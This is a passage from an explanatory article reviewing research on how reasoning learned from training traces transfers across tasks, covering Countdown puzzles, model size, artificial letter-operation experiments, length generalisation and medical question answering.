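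Solving the puzzle requires trying options, checking them against the rules, backtracking and setting a subgoal, but no knowledge beyond arithmetic. Training on 20,000 puzzles like this improved the 14B model's results in maths, programming and science, but slightly lowered its IFEval score.

The model trained on tidy maths solutions gives a rough estimate of how much of these gains could come from learning the answer format. It learned to set out a solution and box the result, without any searching. It gained 7.3 points on MMLU-Pro, about twice the Countdown model's 3.6, so format could explain Countdown's gain there without any general procedure. On GPQA-Diamond it gained 4.2 points, about half of the Countdown model's 8.9. The estimate is rough because tidy solutions may teach more than format.

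The rest of the science gain is also uncertain. The Countdown model finished 4.7 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond, or about nine questions, but two training passes earlier it led by only 1.2 points. In programming, it led by between 2.9 and 4.5 points at each of the last three tests. In competition maths, it led by 25 points. The Countdown result is therefore good evidence that a habit of searching and checking can carry over from a toy game to hard maths, fair evidence for a small effect on programming, and weak evidence for any effect on science.

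### Larger and stronger base models

Model size made a large difference. The table shows scores before and after eight passes over long maths traces. InternLM2.5-20B comes from a different developer than the other models and is weaker than expected for its size.

| Base model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Average GPQA-Diamond answer after training (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
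| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 28,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 18,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 14,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 9,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.7 → 91.7 | 17.6 → 45.1 | 28.6 → 55.6 | 11,600 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 80.3 | 17.6 → 26.0 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 15,800 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, even in maths. Ren and colleagues conclude that it imitated the look of long reasoning without the substance. In one of their examples, it found the right candidates for a number problem early on, then announced dozens of times that it would check them, until it ran out of tokens. Its average GPQA-Diamond answer was close to the limit, so most of its answers can't have finished. The score of 9.4 therefore shows that the model failed to stop, and leaves open how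 well it would have done if someone had closed its thinking and asked for an answer. (It did gain 12 points on MMLU-Pro, where its answers were about half as long.)

The 4B model's large gain in science probably came from learning to answer the question, not from transfer. It scored 14.6 before training, well below the 25 that guessing would give, so it often failed to produce a readable answer. After training, it scored 37.9 with long maths traces, 38.2 with tidy solutions and 38.6 with Countdown. Training sets this different would probably not have led to such similar scores if the gain came from transfer.

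The effect of model size also depends on which model wrote the traces. When the researchers used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B for the same kind of maths problems, the 8B model scored 42.1 instead of 31.0 on LiveCodeBench, and 55.0 instead of 48.5 on GPQA-Diamond. The 14B model's programming score hardly changed, and its science score was 5.4 points lower. The 8B model could therefore transfer more to programming than its first result suggested, and the best traces for one model may not be the best for another.

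Model size alone is a poor guide to how much a model gains from training on Countdown. The training raised InternLM2.5-20B's MATH500 score by only 0.8 points, compared with 13.7 for the smaller Qwen3-14B, and left InternLM's GPQA-Diamond score at 25.3, about the level of guessing. Ren and colleagues attribute this to InternLM's weaker starting knowledge, since a search procedure is of little use to a model that doesn't know the relevant maths. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B complicate that explanation. It started with the same LiveCodeBench score as InternLM, 17.6, but reached 34.4 after training, compared with 22.1 for InternLM. Qwen2.5-14B also gained 18 points on MATH500. Its 12-point lead over InternLM on that test before training may partly explain the gain, but something else in Qwen's pretraining probably helped too.

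### Had the base models seen reasoning traces before?

One possible explanation for the gains in science and programming is earlier exposure to reasoning. Developers now include synthetic reasoning traces in the later stages of pretraining, as Olmo-3's did, and a model that has already seen many of them may need little further training to reason the same way. Wang and colleagues showed that a well-chosen opening improved Qwen3-14B's maths without any training, and Gandhi and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model checked its work and backtracked before anyone trained it to. If Qwen models already have these habits, fine-tuning could be bringing them out rather than teaching new ones.

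A further experiment by Ren and colleagues fits this view. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long traces for programming problems instead of maths.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Programming | 95.7 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

On the harder tests, each training set gave the higher score in its own subject, but the programming traces raised maths scores nearly as much as the maths traces did, and the two science scores were within two questions of each other. Elicitation predicts such a small effect of training subject, but so does the hypothesis that the model learned one general procedure, which either subject can teach. The comparison is also imperfect because the two sets had different teachers and programming-contest problems contain a good deal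 of maths.

Results from InternLM2.5 offer some evidence against elicitation. The model came out in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and long traces became common online, so it is unlikely to have seen many of them in pretraining. Fine-tuning on long maths traces still raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 17.6 to 26.0, while tidy solutions to the same problems left it at 17.9. Answer format doesn't seem to explain the gain. Elicitation is still possible, because any base model will have seen people check and correct themselves in ordinary web text.

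Ren and colleagues leave the question open, saying only that what a model learned in pretraining shapes what it can learn from fine-tuning, which both sides would accept. A direct test would be to repeat their experiment on two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included reasoning traces.

### Traces that branch too often

Some correct traces make much better training data than others. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers by having both answer the same set of about 500,000 maths problems and keeping only the correct traces. The table gives each student's average over five maths tests.

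| Student | Traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Traces from gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The DeepSeek students had a lower training loss (0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6), mostly because their traces contain a larger share of easy tokens, such as those in routine arithmetic. At words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", the two groups of students had similar losses of 1.5 and 1.8, so the DeepSeek students had learned the difficult parts hardly any better. Neither training for longer nor raising the limit on answer length from 32,000 tokens to 96,000 closed the gap in scores.

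The researchers attribute the gap to branching. They had another model label the steps in a sample of traces, and it labeled 33% of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new idea, compared with 23% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek's traces also moved more often from one proposal to another without working out the first. Models trained on those traces did the same and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace and trained again, models trained on gpt-oss's traces lost more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek's, which suggests that more of DeepSeek's steps were unnecessary.

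To test the explanation more directly, Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6 after training on the half with the fewest and 56.2 after training on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered its score from 57.4 to 54.5, so the benefit didn't come from shorter traces. Filtering by these words closed less than half of the gap to gpt-oss, so branching explains at most part of why gpt-oss was the better teacher.

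All five tests were mathematical, so this is evidence about harder maths problems, not other subjects. It also seems to conflict with the Countdown result, because Countdown is largely a matter of trying combinations and dropping them. But a Countdown player can finish and check each attempt in a line or two, while the DeepSeek traces often left an idea before testing it. Perhaps seeing attempts followed through is what helps a student model.

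### The same problems with reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base by RL on the same maths problems, with the same batch size, limit on answer length and number of updates. Both RL runs rewarded the model for separating its thinking from its answer, but one gave this reward only when the answer was correct, while the other gave it whether or not the answer was correct.

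| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| RL, format rewarded for right answers only | 86.6 | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| RL, format rewarded every time | 86.0 | 17.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

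SFT beat RL by a wide margin on every reasoning test, whereas Huan and colleagues had found the reverse in programming. But neither RL run improved much at maths, so there was much less new skill to carry over. These runs reached at most 19.7 on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' RL run raised the same base model's score from 13.0 to 55.7. Given their small gains in maths, the RL runs improved a fair amount in other domains, including by 5.6 to 6.5 points in programming.

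The SFT student also had help from Qwen3-32B, a larger model already trained to reason. The researchers did not match total computation, and they warn that RL is sensitive to reward design and can stall when a model's attempts become too alike. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, but their result shows that SFT on maths can improve performance in programming and science without lowering IFEval scores, at least for a strong base model that trains on good traces for long enough.

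## Models trained on an artificial alphabet: new combinations, lengths and formats

Researchers can rule out elicitation by training a small model from scratch on an artificial task, because they then know every example it has seen. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, first released in August 2025 and since revised. Their results are the strongest controlled evidence that a model can learn to write out steps and still fail on slightly different problems.

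### Two operations on four letters

Each problem consists of a string of four letters and two operations to apply to it. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. For example, applying F1 to AABD gives NNOQ, and then applying F2 gives NOQN. The training text for this problem contains the question, the intermediate string NNOQ with a note that F2 remains, and the answer NOQN. There are 456,976 possible strings. The standard model is a very small transformer with four layers and about 68,000 weights.

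The researchers trained separate models on different pairs of operations and tested them on F1 followed by F1. The table gives full-chain accuracy, which requires both the steps and the answer to be right.

| Pairs in the training data | Accuracy on F1, then F1 |
| --- | --- |
| F1, then F1 | 100% |
| The other three pairs (F1 then F2, F2 then F1, F2 then F2) | 0.01% |
| F1, then F2 only | 0% |
| F2, then F2 only | 0% |

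The second row matters most because that model had practised F1 as the first operation and as the second, but never twice in a row. The last row means little because nothing in that model's training data defined F1, so no learner could have guessed what it stood for.

### When the steps and the answer disagree

The model in the second row got the intermediate strings right but nearly all the final answers wrong. An example from the third row shows how this happens. Given HUSP and the instruction to apply F1 twice, the model correctly wrote UHFC after the first step. It then wrote that the remaining operation was F2, as it was in all its training examples, and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because moving each letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started.

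In the opposite case, a model trained to apply F1 and then F2 gave correct answers but wrong steps when the order was reversed. For AABD, the intermediate string in the reversed order should be ABDA. The model wrote NNOQ, as it had in training, but still reached the correct answer, NOQN, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. If only the answers had been checked, this would have looked like successful transfer.

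Even the 0.01% is probably a coincidence. On a string such as ANAN, both operations give NANA, so the model gets the right answer whichever one it uses. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 strings, or about 0.006%, so a model that always used the wrong second operation would score about what this one did. Zhao and colleagues explain a similar score in another test the same way.

A third operation, F3, reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 does matter, and models trained on one order scored 0% on the other, on both steps and answers. Another model was trained on every pair of F2 and F3 except F3 followed by F3. On that missing pair, it wrote all the intermediate strings correctly, but only 9.2% of its answers were correct. If it had always applied F2 second, it would have been right on one string in 26, or 3.8%, so it seems to have applied the correct operation occasionally.

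### New lengths, letters and formats

Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with strings of two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV, which matched the length of its training strings, instead of the correct TYYDV. Padding the training text to a fixed length didn't help, but grouping the text in a way that exposed the model to varying lengths improved performance.

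Changing the number of steps caused similar failures. A model trained only to apply F1 twice had to apply it once to AABD. It wrote NOAZNNOQ, which ends in the correct answer, NNOQ, and then continued to AABD, the result of a second application. When the researchers replaced some two-step training problems with one-step ones, the model got better at one-step problems and worse at two-step ones.

Models did just as badly with unfamiliar letters. A model trained on strings of letters from A to M had to apply F2 and then F1 to NNNQ. The first step only requires moving an N to the end, but the model wrote AACE, using letters from its training strings. Accuracy also fell to zero when the test strings were new arrangements of familiar letters. This second failure is better evidence of narrow learning, since moving a letter to the end works the same way for every string.

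To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols, and insertions lowered it most. But some of these changes alter the problem itself. If a noise symbol replaces a letter, the original letter can't be recovered from the question, and deleting an operation turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem. The results therefore overstate the effect of changing only the format.

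The software blogger Sean Goedecke criticised the paper and noted how small its model was. In the paper's current version, the researchers repeated the tests on models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter problems.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained combination, two steps | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
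| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| Noise level of 5% | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| Noise level of 30% | 1.09% | 0.22% |

Size and pretraining therefore didn't prevent the failures. But the models trained on 24,000 batches of 128 nearly identical examples, and training this narrow would teach almost any model to produce two steps whatever the question.

After training on F1 applied twice, the small model couldn't work out a new combination without examples. When the researchers added examples of F2 applied twice, a share of about 0.015% was enough for it to generalise quickly to that pair. If the share refers to the full set of strings, that is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. However, 70 strings can't cover the other 456,900, so the model must have learned a rule that works on strings it never saw.

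### What the theorem proves

The paper also offers a mathematical argument. In the version that its proof establishes, the bound is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on any problem. $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, and its last term shrinks as the training set grows.

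The paper uses this bound to argue that chain-of-thought reasoning must weaken as test problems move away from the training data. But it is an upper bound, so it limits how high the loss can be and sets no minimum. A model that had fully learned both operations would have no loss on any test and would still satisfy the inequality.

The bound doesn't limit the loss in the disputed cases, where the model is tested on new combinations. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, so $B = 1$. A test on a new combination never overlaps with the training data, so $\Delta = 1$ and the formula puts the error rate at no more than 200%, plus the other terms. The limit already reaches 100% when $\Delta = 0.5$. The formula therefore gives the same uninformative limit whether the model succeeds or fails.

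A second theorem does limit success, stating that the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially with the number of new elements in a problem. But the proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is the decline it is supposed to explain. The threshold beyond which the decline begins is also zero or below, although the theorem states that it is positive. The evidence against transfer therefore comes only from the experiments.

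### Two operations may be too few

The most important experiment has a design weakness. The model in the second row of the first table trained on three of the four possible pairs, and whenever F1 came first in those pairs, F2 came second. The model could therefore solve every training problem by automatically applying F2 after an initial F1, without reading the second operation. It had no reason to learn that any operation can follow any other, and its error on HUSP is the one this shortcut would produce.

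An earlier experiment used far more combinations and got the opposite result. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), transformers trained on step-by-step examples of 30 to 100 combinations of functions handled 3,125 new combinations almost perfectly. Those models had seen about 1% to 3% of the combinations, compared with 75% in Zhao's experiment. The number of different combinations seen in training seems to matter more than their share of the total, probably because learning a shortcut for each one becomes harder than learning the general rule.

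Variety was not enough by itself, since models trained only on single functions did not learn to combine them. LSTMs, an older kind of network, also failed to learn this, even when trained on the same combinations as the transformers. Both experiments used artificial tasks, so they do not establish what happens with ordinary text, but they do show that a model can learn to combine known steps in new ways if its training rewards doing so.

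### Longer problems

Earlier work had found that models trained on written steps struggle with larger problems. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication with the working written out. The model did well on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that such models piece together fragments of calculations from training without learning a general procedure. Multiplication is a hard case because the number of steps and the amount of information to keep track of increase as the numbers get longer.

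*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) proves that gradient-based training can find a procedure that works on problems much longer than those used in training. In the task studied, a model starts from a known state and applies a series of actions, writing down the state after each one. One example is a pointer on a dial with six positions, where each action turns the pointer by some amount. With two positions, this is the parity problem. At each step, the model has to find the current state and the next action in the text.

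How far the skill extends depends on the kind of action. On the dial, only one action leads from any given position to another. If the actions shuffle five cards and the model tracks one card, 24 different shuffles move that card from first place to third. Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns both tasks. It can solve dial problems much longer than those it trained on, but card problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Because many shuffles move the card in the same way, the model's attention is less sharply focused on the relevant text, and irrelevant text interferes more as the problem grows.

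Their experiments support this. After training on problems with five actions, the model was nearly perfect on dial problems with up to 160. It did much worse with the cards, so the researchers had it write solutions to problems with 10 actions, trained it on those solutions, and repeated this with 20 and 40. The final model did as well with the cards as the earlier one had with the dial, up to 160 actions.

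These models had no positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer. They found each action by the name of the variable it referred to, and still focused on the right text when the researchers shuffled the actions. Huang and colleagues suggest that positional encoding causes some of the failures at new lengths that others have reported. That could apply to Zhao's standard model, which used a GPT-2 design that learns a separate marker for each position. The tasks also differ, because more actions on the dial add steps of the same size, while a longer string in Zhao's task makes every step larger.

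Training on varied lengths seems to help too. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed RL on a task in which a model must follow links from a starting point to the end of a chain and is rewarded only for the final answer. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer learns to follow the links one at a time and can then handle longer chains, provided that enough training problems start near the end. Without those easy problems, the model hardly learns at all. Zhao's two-step models also had no shorter problems to learn from, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they trained by imitation.

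### Finer steps

Writing out every step can help a great deal when the test problems differ in size from the training problems. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on answers alone with models trained on complete steps. In one task, the model counts the ways to reach the end of a path by moving one, two or three squares at a time, with some squares blocked. The count for an open square is the sum of the counts for the three squares before it, so each step needs only a few earlier results. The table gives accuracy on problem sizes absent from the training data.

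| Task | Training → test | Answers only | With steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting paths | 20 and 40 squares → 30 | 21% | 81% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 numbers → 10 | 14% | 75% |
| Recovering and using equations, first version | Different numbers of variables and equations | 2% | 96% |
| Recovering and using equations, second version | Different numbers of variables and equations | 13% | 91% |

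The scoring was stricter for the models that wrote steps, because their intermediate results also had to be right. Even with 10 million examples, models trained on answers alone reached only about 30% on the new sizes in the first two tasks. Keeping only 30% to 50% of the steps in the traces made the results on new sizes worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to each step repeating the information it needs, which turns a large problem into a series of small, familiar ones. But in the first two tasks, the test size lies between two training sizes, which is easier than going beyond them. The third task used a pretrained model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which may already have known how to solve equations. Still, the results show that a change in the data does not always cause the collapse that Zhao found.

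### When written proofs do harm

In *Boule or Baguette?* (February 2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan found that writing out steps can help on some problems and hurt on others within a single subject. They built a collection of 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "if". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to judge whether a statement was true. Some models learned to write a proof first, while others gave the verdict directly. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements that needed longer ones.

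The researchers distinguished breadth, the number of different statements of a given size, from depth, the number of proof steps.

| Kind of statement | Shape | Method that did better on longer proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any statement | Broad and fairly shallow | Proof first |
| Statements using only "if … then" | Broad and fairly shallow | Proof first |
| Whether a given statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Very narrow | Direct verdict |
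| Whether pigeons must share a limited number of holes | Narrow and very deep | Direct verdict |

On the pigeon problems, giving a verdict directly scored up to 50 points higher than writing a proof first, mainly because models often failed to finish their proofs. When they did reach a verdict, they tended to make fewer errors of judgement. Leaving proofs unfinished resembles the early stage of long-chain training, when Ren's student models wrote until they ran out of tokens, and differs from writing the wrong operation.

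Having only two possible verdicts also favours the direct method, since a model may find a clue to the answer without working through the problem. In a narrow family of statements, the clue may be reliable even for larger cases. Tong and colleagues also found that models sometimes reached the right verdict after an invalid proof.

To test whether the pattern was specific to logic, one-layer transformers were trained on a simpler task: deciding whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. As the number of chains grew, direct answers became less accurate over longer distances, while models that listed the whole chain stayed accurate. Increasing the length of the chains instead favored direct answers. Doubling the model's width let direct models learn chains twice as long, but models that wrote out the chain could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long, because the relevant symbol becomes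 harder to pick out as the written text grows.

### Theorems and worked problems in real mathematics

The letter experiments suggest that a model may learn the sequence of steps in its examples without learning when each step applies. Peng, Yang and colleagues made a similar argument about ordinary mathematics in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (May 2026). They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to triangles with different angles. The theorem requires a right angle, but models tended to answer yes when the question contained the words "right angle", even if the triangle had none.

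The remedy was to train on theorems instead of problems and solutions. Another model extracted about 6,400 principles from the training problems of MATH. For each one, the training text states the theorem, its conditions and how its terms correspond to the objects in a problem. It also gives examples and a case where the theorem fails. Other texts show how to combine theorems. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on problems and solutions.

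| Model | Test | Before training | Problems and solutions | Theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | GSM1K, school arithmetic | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | LiveBench, mathematics | 35.6 | 45.4 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GeoQA, geometry with diagrams | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 |

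All the models had already learned to follow instructions. Training on theorems usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning, though ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on LiveBench with the smallest model and also improved Mistral's MATH500 score. For GeoQA, the model trained only on text and then had to read diagrams. This changed the format but not the subject, since the theorems came from GeoQA's own training problems. Updating only the model's feed-forward layers raised the score further, to 69.7.

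The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning theorems. A language model wrote the theorem texts, while people wrote the MATH solutions, and several earlier experiments had found that models learn less from human solutions. Each theorem also came with at least two worked examples, so the students saw theorems applied to particular cases. Ordinary fine-tuning made answers much longer, from 463 to 1,504 tokens on one set of olympiad problems, so some of its losses may come from answers that rambled or never finished.

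Training on theorems modestly reduced the errors it targets. On MATH500, the smallest model misapplied a theorem's conditions 45.4 times per 100 answers before training, 48.0 times after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.0 times after training on theorems. Its accuracy rose by almost nine points, so something else probably contributed to the gain.

In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on theorems reached the right answer through faulty steps. Asked to solve $(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$, it gave 3, 5 and 7. But when it expanded the right-hand side, it wrote $400x$ instead of $600x$. The factors it gave a few lines later are correct but don't follow from its own equation.

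## Subjects that depend on knowledge: medicine, and culture across languages

While a maths problem usually contains most of what a solver needs, a medical question often depends on a fact that reasoning can't supply, such as which chemotherapy drug damages hearing. In such subjects a model can reason logically and still be wrong, so several groups have tried to score its facts and its reasoning separately.

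### Separate scores for knowledge and reasoning

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025) uses GPT-4o to split each medical answer into steps, then computes two scores. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose medical claims agree with passages from textbooks. Information Gain measures how much the steps raise another model's confidence in the correct answer:

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1}-\text{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0-\text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

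Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\text{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step $i$. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to that answer. If two steps raise that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, perplexity falls from 4 to 2 and the gain is 1 per step.

The second form of the equation follows from the first because the middle terms cancel. It shows a weakness in the measure, which is that the same rise scores only 0.5 when it takes four steps. The paper reports that SFT lowered Information Gain by 38.9% on average and treats this as a loss of reasoning quality, but longer traces alone would lower the score.

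The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which had been trained mostly on reasoning traces about maths and code. Both were then fine-tuned on about 40,000 medical questions with reasoning traces, and a second version of each was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model after medical training | Average accuracy, five medical tests | MedQA | PubMedQA | Knowledge Index |
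| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 52.8 | 62.6 | 71.2 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, SFT | 38.1 | 35.7 | 66.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT and RL | 60.0 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, SFT and RL | 31.5 | 32.6 | 50.7 | 54.3 |

MedQA questions follow the style of the US medical licensing exam. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question, so it needs less stored knowledge. After SFT, the distilled model was 27 points behind on MedQA but only 5 behind on PubMedQA, which suggests that missing facts were a large part of its problem. They can't be the whole problem, because RL then made the distilled model worse on all five tests.

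The distilled model's handicap may also predate its reasoning training. DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in maths, rather than from the general Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the traces with that of different pretraining.

In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test, with no medical training on either side. They compared s1.1-32B with its starting model on exam questions in several languages. In medicine, accuracy fell by up to nearly 10%, even in English and French. Longer thinking did not help much. Accuracy was 73.0% with a limit of 500 thinking tokens, 73.8% with 4,000 and 71.0% with 8,000. Huan's maths-trained SFT student also got worse at health exams, and Hu's RL on maths did not help with medicine. Across four experiments with different models, training on maths-like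 problems did little to improve performance in medicine and sometimes harmed it.

### Medical questions that need reasoning and ones that need recall

Medical tests mix simple recall with diagnosis. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. It agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert did. Across 11 medical and scientific tests, it marked only 32.8% of questions as reasoning-heavy. (A classifier that saw nothing but the number of words was right 72% of the time, so part of the distinction is simply that diagnosis questions describe a patient at length.)

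Models scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 64.3% of them right, compared with 75.3% of the other questions. That doesn't prove the models reason badly, because a diagnosis also requires facts, usually more than one.

Thapa and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three medical datasets, each with its traces and without them.

| Training or prompt | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
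| --- | --- | --- |
| No training, direct answer | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| No training, prompt to think step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| medical-o1, answers only | 55.1 | 41.7 |
| medical-o1, traces from GPT-4o | 56.6 | 42.1 |
| MedReason, answers only | 55.1 | 44.4 |
| MedReason, traces from GPT-4o | 54.9 | 41.2 |
| m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| m23k, long traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5 | 47.1 |

Adding GPT-4o's traces to the answers barely helped, and in one dataset it lowered performance. Adding the longer traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave a gain of 8 to 9 points on both knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions. This resembles the contrast between short and long chains in maths, though the teacher differs here too. Compared with the untrained model prompted to think step by step, the gain is 3.6 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 6.4 on reasoning-heavy ones.

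The researchers also started each model's response with a tentative wrong answer, to see whether it would recover. The m23k student's overall accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 45.3%. When a quarter of the training traces opened with a wrong answer and then corrected it, accuracy under the same test was 53.8%. Fairly few changes to the data can therefore teach a model to correct a wrong first answer in medicine.

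### More right answers, more wrong steps

All these scores depend on the final answer or on a rough check of the facts. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (May 2026), Jiang, Peng and colleagues checked the individual steps of a student model before and after distillation, and found that its answers had improved while its steps had become less reliable.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode off, wrote two solutions to each of 10,178 MedQA training questions. When it kept failing a question, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. These traces made up 4.3% of the total. The researchers then fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on the traces with LoRA. On the 1,273 test questions, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When they scored the most common of its 64 answers to each question, accuracy rose from 74.7%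 to 84.1%. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely after fine-tuning.

For the audit, another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged one trace per question. Its input was the question, the correct answer and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and check only for factual errors. The student's share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. In one case both versions of the student chose the right option, but the trained one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

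The change looks somewhat less dramatic in counts than in percentages. After training, the student's average trace had 3.2 wrong steps, up about a third from 2.4, and 3.2 right ones, down from 5.6.

Two clinicians independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found that the error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8% after training, and the other found a rise from 23.7% to 36.6%. These increases of about 13 points are smaller than the 20 points from Kimi's labels but confirm the direction, and the clinicians considered most of the errors medically substantive. Two smaller judging models also labelled more steps as wrong after training, but they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps were correct, the increases would almost disappear.

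The researchers repeated the measurement under many other conditions.

| Student and test | Accuracy, before → after | Steps judged wrong, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 74.7 → 84.1 (vote) | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| The same, only where both traces end correctly | – | 22.1 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with a weaker teacher, MedQA | 74.7 → 78.8 (vote) | 30.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 78.9 → 86.8 (vote) | 31.5 → 37.9 |
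| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |

The students tested on MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exams, and MedBullets5, a set of harder patient cases, had trained only on MedQA. On MedMCQA, the new way of writing carried over and the gain in accuracy did not. (The error rates on MedBullets5 are higher partly because the researchers cut those traces into steps differently.)

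The effect also remained when the measurement was changed. With the correct answer hidden from the judge, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. The gap was 18.6 points per question after the original student's steps were rewritten as smooth prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline. It was 15.2 points when all traces were cut into pieces of equal length. But the traces written towards a known answer account for about a quarter of the effect, since a student trained without them showed a gap of 11.8 points instead of 16.0.

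### Where the accuracy came from

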